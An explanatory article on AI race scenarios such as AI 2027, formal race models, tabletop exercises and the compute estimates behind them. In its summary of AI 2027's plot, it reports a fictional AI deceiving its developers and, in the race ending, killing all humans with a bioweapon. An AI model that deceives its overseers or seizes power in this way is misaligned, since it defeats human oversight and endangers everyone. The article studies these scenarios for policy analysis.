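# AI race scenarios such as AI 2027, and what they imply for governing computing power

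## What an AI race scenario is and why computing power matters in it

An AI race scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of companies and states competing to build ever more capable AI. Its writers start from the present, make assumptions about chips, money, research speed and politics, and work out what the rivals would do next, often month by month. Some write these accounts to explore where a competition might lead, others to test a policy by looking for the point in the story where it fails. Computing power, or compute, is central to these scenarios because it strongly affects how fast each rival can move. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, and outsiders have a better chance of counting and controlling it than any other part of AI development.

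The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worked out the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it as a readable story. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released it on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2027 OpenBrain automates coding and then most of its own research, China steals its model, and OpenBrain's staff discover that their AI has been lying to them. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, the US government deploys the AI throughout its military and administration, and the AI eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and builds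 a superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at essentially every cognitive task). This AI is loyal to a small committee of executives and officials, who use it largely for good. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that, when they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI but their median dates were somewhat later.

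The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 12 to 2029 and 10 to 2030, and spreads the other 43 thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 per cent. A reader who takes the year in the title for a median will overestimate the authors' confidence in an early date.

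### Forecasts, explorations and prescriptions

Futures researchers have long disagreed about what the word "scenario" covers. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to the field, sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. A forecast addresses what will happen and assigns probabilities to outcomes. An exploratory scenario follows one of many possible paths in detail to see where it leads. A prescriptive scenario starts from a recommended action and predicts its effects. One study can combine these types, and the guide acknowledges that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would not have called anything predictive a scenario.

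*AI 2027* is partly predictive and partly exploratory. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aim for predictive accuracy and recommend nothing, but they also describe the result as one of many possible futures. A set of five scenarios from CFG, a Brussels think tank, is more plainly exploratory. The scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether AI-automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete.

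The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by largely the same team as *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this agreement but does not predict that it will happen, only what its later effects would be. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown" and quotes Larsen's hope of stretching the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

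Different kinds of scenario are open to different criticisms. A forecast is wrong if events turn out differently. Events can't refute an exploratory scenario in the same way, because nobody claimed it would happen, but readers can still question whether each step follows from the one before. With a prescriptive scenario, readers can doubt whether governments would ever adopt the policy and whether it would work if they did.

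*AI 2027* reached readers well outside AI research. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists the policy researcher Helen Toner and the philosopher William MacAskill among its reviewers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly recommended it, but cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo at length for the New York Times. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Vice President JD Vance claims to have read the scenario. Its authors' forecasting records helped it gain this attention. Kokotajlo's team says that a scenario he wrote in 2021 got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranked first on the leaderboard of a forecasting competition run by RAND, an American research organisation.

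Marcus, who had seen part of a draft, calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He objects that vivid detail makes a story feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. For example, if the plot needs eight independent developments and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. But Marcus assumes independence for simplicity, and an AI that has automated coding makes automated research more likely, so the steps are partly dependent. Any story told in this much detail would also score close to zero, including one that came true, so a low score is little evidence against a broad outcome that many different paths could reach.

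Marcus's complaint about mechanism is harder to answer. Each AI system in the plot is much better than the last, but he thinks the text never explains how anyone builds it and relies on the thriller's suspense to keep readers from noticing. He also fears that such stories speed up the race they warn against by helping AI companies raise money and encouraging hawks in Washington and Beijing. That is plausible, though he doesn't measure either effect.

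### Why rivals rush

Race dynamics are the pressure on each rival to be less cautious because it fears that another will succeed first. This pressure can exist even if nobody wants a race. For example, suppose two developers, North and South, are each deciding whether to test their systems carefully or rush. Each values the outcome at 4 if both are careful, 3 if it rushes while the other is careful, 2 if both rush, and 0 if it alone is careful and loses. Both therefore prefer mutual caution. If North estimates that South will be careful with probability *p*, the expected value to North is 4*p* for caution and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, for rushing. Caution is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds. At even odds North rushes, South reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

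The scores are invented, but they show that inspection matters because *p* rises when each side can see what the other is doing. Inspection would not be enough if the reward for rushing alone were 5 instead of 3. Each side would then score higher by rushing whatever the other did, so an agreement would also need a penalty for rushing.

In *AI 2027* this pressure peaks where the story splits, when OpenBrain has worrying but inconclusive evidence that its AI has turned against it and China is only a few months behind. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* concludes more generally that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. It adds that the earlier theft made this worse by shrinking the American lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also warns of an "AI arms race"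 and suggests that trusted ways of checking claims about AI development could reduce the danger.

### Training, running and the units of compute

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Running the model, called inference, applies the finished weights to a new question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training, but a popular service answers millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went to inference. In a race scenario, inference also matters because a company can run many copies of its AI to do research.

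Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that rules can use either measure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both, requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

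The usual unit for comparing chips is Nvidia's H100. Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputing, lists its peak at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or about 10¹⁵. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to *AI 2027* give OpenBrain a cluster equal to 2.5 million H100s and a training run of 150 days. Calculating the total computation in that run also requires a utilisation rate, because chips wait for data and for one another and so never stay at their peak for long. The same notes use 40 per cent for a later cluster.

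- Speed: 2,500,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 10²¹ FLOP per second
- Time: 150 days × 86,400 seconds = about 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds
- Total: 10²¹ × 1.3 × 10⁷ = about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is roughly 650 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A developer with a modest cluster can also reach a large total by training for longer. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

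Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, or H100e. The research institute Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI compares speeds at 8-bit precision where it can, and the H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. Anyone converting H100e back into FLOP therefore needs to state the precision, or the result could be off by a factor of two.

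H100e also leaves out memory and networking. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* instead uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data, to estimate how many AI research agents a stock of chips can run. Two countries with equal H100e may differ in capacity if one must link a mix of slower chips.

For scale, Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

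### Why compute attracts governance

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, first because of its physical scale. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips or more, housed in buildings that can cover several football fields and need a lot of power and cooling. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the size class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023.

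Chips are also physical objects, so while one developer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

Finally, few companies can make AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. An authority that monitored these few plants could record new AI chips as they were made. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

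Algorithms and data, unlike computing power, are easy to copy. Anyone who has downloaded a paper can share it at almost no cost, even if the original is withdrawn. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Model weights are expensive to produce, but once they exist, they are a file. In *AI 2027*, one of OpenBrain's models takes up about 10 terabytes, which is large enough to slow a thief down, but anyone who copies the file has the model. A single copy can run on relatively little hardware, which is hard to detect. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI cannot contain the worst risks alone, and that governments also need some control over development while it still depends on large clusters.

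*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that builds on this reasoning, would cap the size of training runs, locate existing chips and track new ones. It argues that these checks are practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. It would also restrict research into algorithms, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. This is a weakness in governing by compute, since a limit that is safe today may be too loose in a few years, and the clusters that inspectors must find get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as that happens. Even when inspectors know where a data centre is, they can learn little from outside, since the same building can hold a forbidden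 training run or an ordinary web service.

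## Choosing a formal model, a role-played game or a written scenario

Researchers have three main ways to study an AI race before it happens. They can build a formal model that reduces the race to a few variables and calculate what rational rivals would do, ask people to play the rivals for a few hours, or write out one course of events in detail. The choice between North and South was a small formal model, with two players, two options and invented scores. Larger models let the amount of caution vary, so researchers can study what raises or lowers it.

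### Formal models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later work on AI races still uses as a starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and precautions slow them down. Four quantities describe the contest:

- Capability (*c*) is a team's skill at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random, and every value from 0 to μ is equally likely. If μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
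- Safety (*s*) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, works as intended and causes no disaster.
- Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- The number of teams is *n*.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster.

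Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams are then in the same position, so the model has an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s* and none can gain by changing its own. To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

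- Benefit: its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning safely is worth *s*, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- Cost: the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The team has no reason to move when gain and loss are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

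*s* = μ/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, and the risk is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose *s* = 1/5, and the risk is 80 per cent. The danger rises with the number of teams because a team's own precautions only matter if it wins, and one of five teams wins only a fifth of the time. If two teams both started at *s* = 0.7, either could cut its safety by 0.01 and gain about 0.007 but lose only 0.005, so both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5. Each would then have a 25 per cent chance of winning safely, compared with 50 per cent if both took full precautions.

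Reducing enmity might make the race safer. With enmity at 0.5, the formula has each team take full precautions in a race between two teams, and choose *s* = 0.4 in a race between five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits, which would work much like lower enmity because losing would be less bad.

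Their more surprising finding is that teams take greater risks when they know more. If every team knows every capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it accepted defeat. It accepts defeat if Δ is at least *se*, so the leader can set its safety no higher than Δ/*e* without being overtaken. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead sets its safety at 0.1, which makes the risk 90 per cent. With μ = *e* = 1, the risk averaged over all possible draws is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, up from 50 and 80. At these values the risks are the same if each team knows only its own capability.

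In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but the other results depend on the settings. If capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk of disaster when each knows only its own capability. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

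The information here is about rivals' capability, whereas North needed to know whether South was being careful, so this doesn't necessarily count against inspections. An inspection that shows a rival keeping its promises can calm a race, but it might also reveal that the rival is only weeks behind.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the finding of *Racing to the Precipice*. In its model, better performance improves a state's odds of winning, and a race is "decisive" if a small lead improves them a lot. When capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close compete harder. Overall, public information is less dangerous than private information unless the race is very decisive. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible because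 the highest score always wins, so the paper's warning applies best where a tiny lead is enough to win.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose only once. *The IAEA Solution* models a competition that develops over time, in which rivals can sometimes reduce the risk through a bargain. The state that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

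Results like these depend heavily on the modeller's choice of payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety while its rival continues therefore always becomes less secure, so both race. The formula omits the chance of disaster, so this conclusion is largely built in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead gives a state 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, and sets the safety of a racing state at 0.85. If 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster, two evenly matched states that both pause can each expect 1 − *W*/2, while a state that races can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. When *W* is below 0.3, racing against a state that has paused therefore lowers a state's expected payoff. Anyone relying on either model has to judge how bad losing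 would be, because that can't be determined from the algebra.

Formal models also leave out any move that their equations don't represent. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, nobody can steal a rival's work, attack its data centres or ask a government for help.

### Role-played games

In a tabletop exercise, participants act for companies, governments and sometimes AI systems, while a facilitator works out the consequences. The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. It begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The designers start there because they consider it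 the last point in the story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

Most sessions of the game end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every session, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions escalate to a third world war. In some, the governments react so little that the leading company ends up with the power. The project gives no counts for these outcomes. The game also can't show whether better security would have prevented the theft, because it starts with the theft.

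Intelligence Rising, an older exercise that grew out of role-plays at Oxford and Cambridge, has a fuller published record. Four teams usually play, two as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A turn covers about two years and runs as follows:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which.
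3. All teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret.
4. The facilitator resolves everything at once, using dice and each team's scores for budget and for military, cyber and "soft" power.

The most advanced technology on the game's technology tree is "radically transformative AI", with effects on society comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. Any team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. If several teams deploy it, one unsafe system is enough to lead to a bad ending.

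*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The games' rules may explain this, but ignorance doesn't, because many players already knew about AI risk. Players had victory conditions to meet and nothing to gain by waiting in the last turn, whereas real leaders would have to live with the result. Some players paused development before anyone had such a system, and those games often went better, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this caution was less realistic.

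Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial research resources cheated. The question may have given players the idea of cheating, but real governments would probably think of it themselves.

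The games also produced attacks on the leader, which *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. In its model, a team that falls behind can respond only by cutting its own safety. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, sometimes when the leader had done its safety work well. The attackers feared living permanently under a rival's values. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement must guarantee each state's autonomy after someone succeeds, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese win with that guarantee.

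Compute often caused conflict. In around a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of compute, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's chip plants. Such disruption slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and it made the world less stable. Players stole weights or research secrets in nearly every game, and teams that had neglected security often discovered the theft only near the end.

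These findings are the impressions of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also regularly compared notes, so their memories aren't independent. Half the games took place in Britain. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off, from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to. When these players take the role of China's leaders, the game mainly shows how Westerners interested in AI imagine those leaders. The finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States is therefore weak evidence about China.

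Some other results partly follow from the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments reacted too slowly, but they had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They had also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, to surprise players, and were dismayed when the real pace turned out closer to the game's than to their own estimates. A game can show more firmly that a move is available and that informed people find it tempting. A planner who has overlooked the second-placed side's reasons to attack can learn about them from one such game, even without knowing how often an attack would happen.

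### Writing a scenario

Writing a scenario allows time to check each step, whereas a game produces a rough story improvised in an afternoon. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and basing each later period on where the previous one ended. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again with a better idea of where their assumptions led. They say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome.

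This process produced the race ending, which seemed most plausible to Kokotajlo and colleagues. They also wanted to show how things might go better, so they returned to a point in autumn 2027 and wrote a second branch from the same premises, revising it several times. In this slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from that point. They prefer the choice to slow down, but they do not recommend the whole branch as a plan.

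AI 2027 drew on role-played tabletop exercises (about 25 by one of the team's counts, more than a dozen by another) and on comments from over 100 people. The exercises forced the team to specify what each side would do. For 2025 and 2026, the team could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. After that, the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the team acknowledges that its uncertainty increases substantially. The prose is equally concrete throughout, so a reader who skips the notes won't see that the later part is less certain.

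The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked in the opposite direction, mapping possible end states before writing any story. It listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or effects of others. Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up the whole research process at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding limit on development. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

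The team then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out a world without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. It grouped the rest into about ten types. The published set, *The future of AI*, contains five scenarios, which CFG chose for diversity as well as plausibility. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), also has five, built from six uncertainties. It leaves out British policy so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario.

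CFG's list of combinations makes it harder to overlook a possible future, but the team still had to judge which ones to keep. It left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered them less useful for policy, though not unlikely. It also ruled out a US-China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't otherwise give AI such priority. That is open to doubt, because governments can race towards a capability they expect but don't yet have. The five scenarios therefore show a range of possible futures, but they can't be used to estimate how likely misuse or an arms race is.

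CFG's method is better for identifying the futures in which a policy should still work, while writing period by period is better for finding a missing step between the present and one of those futures. A team with enough time could first choose several different end states and then try to write a scenario that leads to each.

### Scenario scrutiny and the objection from detail

A written scenario can also test a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests writing a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and seeing what gets in the way. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes a broader practice, scenario planning, which compares strategies across several plausible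 futures rather than looking for where a single plan fails.

In AI 2027, a law that makes AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision about whether to shut down its suspect AI, and after an AI takeover no court would remain to hear the case. The law might still be worthwhile against ordinary misuse or as part of a larger package, and its supporters can reply that misuse is the more likely danger. The two sides are then arguing about which future to expect, which is more useful than arguing about liability in general.

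"Beat China" is incomplete in a different way, because it leaves open what the United States would do with its lead if it won the race by a year. It could sabotage the Chinese project, sell China access or do nothing, and each choice leads to a different story.

The AI Futures Project also found a gap in its own plan while drafting what became *AI 2040*. Its members wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had built a superhuman coder, but realised that inspectors would lack much of the technology needed to check compliance. They therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

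A reader commenting on the post objected that leaders often act from pride or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be the wrong test. The project accepts that actors can be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but wants the writer to explain why. That is reasonable, though it won't help anyone predict a whim. A policy can also pass the test without being good. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should demand but which isn't enough to win the contract.

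Marcus makes the main objection to detailed scenarios, which is that added detail makes a story more persuasive but less probable. The AI Futures Project concedes that detail can make a scenario too persuasive. It cites the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate an event as more likely when it is easy to imagine, and says anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. It replies that even more confusion goes unnoticed in abstract arguments, that outside reviewers can find what a writer glossed over, and that policies should work in many plausible worlds besides the one in the story.

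This reply is stronger for some kinds of detail than for others. Suppose an agreement needs working verification, signatures from both governments and lasting compliance, with chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed. The chance of all three is 0.21. Someone who hears only "an international agreement" may think of the signing and guess 0.6. Writing out the steps should lower that estimate, because the plan needed all of them from the start. Other details, such as the month of the signing, make the story more vivid but less probable, and don't help readers judge whether the plan works. A scenario writer can reduce this problem by marking which events the conclusion needs.

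How much a scenario's improbability matters depends on its purpose. One plausible story in which a policy fails is enough to show that the policy has a gap, even if the exact events are improbable. Improbability is a much more serious objection to a forecast offered to the public. Most readers of *AI 2027* will remember the plot better than the notes on uncertainty, and reading both endings doesn't lead them to question the premises, because the endings share every premise up to the branch. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor when they rely on a single scenario.

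Several competing scenarios would help. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further work after *AI 2040*, calls for a large set of them, including both predictions and recommendations. He argues that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has ever worked through it concretely. For now, his team has written the most detailed examples, so readers have few others as detailed to compare them with.

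The choice of method depends mainly on the question. The last column of the table gives a check to make before relying on the answer.

| Method | Best for asking | Main way it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | How does one factor, such as the number of rivals, change their incentives? | The payoffs may already contain the conclusion | Change the payoffs and solve it again |
| Role-played game | What might people do under pressure that a planner has missed? | Players, rules and facilitators shape the result | Repeat it with different players and facilitators |
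| Written scenario | Does a forecast or policy hold together step by step? | A vivid path seems more likely than it is | Mark the steps the conclusion needs, and write a rival story |

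## Setting the assumptions about computing power

*AI 2027*'s endings depend on how much computing power each side has. Kokotajlo told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". The scenario's computing figures come from an April 2025 supplement, the *Compute Forecast*, by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project. It starts with the output of the world's chip factories and works down to the number of AI researchers that one company could run. Dean considers the early parts, on production and distribution, fairly independent of the story. The later parts assume that AI automates much of AI research in 2027. Dean calls his breakdown of how a company uses its chips a best guess.

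### From chip factories to a world total

Dean estimates that the world had 10 million H100e of AI compute in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027, which means growth of about 2.25 times a year. He gets this rate by multiplying two others:

- Better chips: 1.35 times a year. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin chip, in wide use by 2027, to be six times as fast as the H100. But Rubin also has about 2.4 times the silicon area, so performance for a given area rises only 2.5 times in three years.
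- More chips: 1.65 times a year, counted in H100-sized pieces of silicon.

To make an AI chip, a manufacturer prints circuits on a silicon wafer, buys stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and joins the two through advanced packaging. Packaging and memory were the constraints in 2025, rather than wafers, because AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Packaging and memory suppliers planned to multiply their capacity by about 1.6 each year. Dean thought they would double it each year, but he divided that growth by 1.2 because each new design is harder to make, so chip production would grow about 1.65 times a year. He expects wafers to run short after 2027 and that growth to fall to about 1.25 times a year.

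Small errors in these rates compound. If chip production grew by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 1.65, the world would have closer to 60 million H100e at the end of 2027.

### Owners, users and China's share

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train models on them, so Dean counts owners and users separately. He expects Microsoft, Google and Amazon each to own 18 per cent of the world's compute by the end of 2027. Among users, he takes OpenAI as an example of a leading company and expects its share to rise from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027. Google's AI developers would use 16 per cent, xAI 12 and Anthropic 11.

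The leading company would then have 15 to 20 million H100e, about 40 times as much as three years earlier, because the world's stock would grow tenfold and the company's share of it fourfold. The growth in share is less certain, because it depends on investors and customers continuing to favour a few companies. If the share stayed at 5 per cent, the company would have only 5 million H100e, even if the production forecast were right.

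Dean forecasts that China's share of computing power use will hardly change, from 14 per cent in late 2024 to about 13 per cent in 2027. To reach the first figure, he counts all the chips of Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, plus half of those in the "rest of the world", because many of these were in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them or smuggle them out. China's supply consists of foreign chips bought legally, smuggled chips, and Chinese-made chips about three years behind Nvidia's. Dean assumes that the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly.

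China does change how it uses its share. In 2024, only 2 or 3 per cent of the world's compute went to Chinese work on frontier AI. By the end of 2027, China puts 90 per cent of its chips into that work, increasingly in a single national project, which raises the work's share of world compute to 12 per cent.

### Use inside the leading company

Dean expects the leading company to move its chips from training and customers to research. The figures below are percentages of its compute.

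| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 13 |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2 | 4 |

The AI researchers get only 6 per cent because Dean thinks there would be more ideas than the available chips could test. Extra AI staff would mostly wait for experiments to finish. Of the compute that goes to internal work, 3 per cent supports alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

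The largest training runs grow quickly until early 2027. Agent-1, the story's first big research model, takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and is finished in February 2026. Agent-2 takes 2 × 10²⁸ and is finished in March 2027. After that the company mostly continues training its existing model, adding about 10²⁸ FLOP each for Agent-3 and Agent-4. The Agent-2 figure follows from the earlier assumptions. The world has an average of 38 million H100 equivalents during the run. The company uses 14 per cent of them and devotes 36 per cent of its share to training, which leaves about 1.9 million. Running for a year at 35 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Dean assumes 30 per cent of peak speed in one place and 40 in another, which changes any such total by a third.

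### From a chip stock to a number of AI researchers

Suppose the leading company has 15 million H100e, Dean's figure for the last quarter of 2027. The number of AI researchers it could run at once works out as follows:

1. The company gives them 6 per cent of its compute, or 900,000 H100e.
2. It runs them on a chip of its own design, which Dean imagines as having the computing power of 100 H100s. That makes 9,000 chips.
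3. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 of these. Dean sets aside 1.8 for other purposes, leaving 11.
4. Every copy of the model needs its own record of the text it is working on. For 20,000 tokens (short pieces of words), this takes up 25 gigabytes, so each chip has room for 440 copies.
5. 9,000 chips × 440 copies = about 4 million AI researchers.

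These researchers are fairly slow. To produce the next token for all 440 copies, a chip has to read the weights and all the records, 16 terabytes in total. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second, about four times what Dean treats as the speed of human thought.

The company could instead spread each model over ten chips and run ten copies on them. The ten chips read 7,200 terabytes a second and need 5.3 terabytes for each token. Each copy would therefore produce about 1,350 tokens a second, but the 9,000 chips would run only 9,000 copies in total.

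| Change to the first calculation | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 45 |
| Half as many chips | 2 million | 45 |
| 12 per cent of compute for AI researchers | 8 million | 45 |
| 262,000 tokens of text for each copy | 300,000 | 45 |
| Ten chips for every ten copies | 9,000 | 1,350 |

The choice of speed changes the answer most, by a factor of 440. It also affects total output, because the fast researchers together produce about 12 million tokens a second and the slow ones about 180 million. An estimate of the number of AI researchers therefore means little without their speed. For late 2027, Dean chooses a point in between, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, and assumes that the best model has by then shrunk to 2 trillion weights. His summary gives a million copies for the same period, but this difference is small compared with the range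 in the table.

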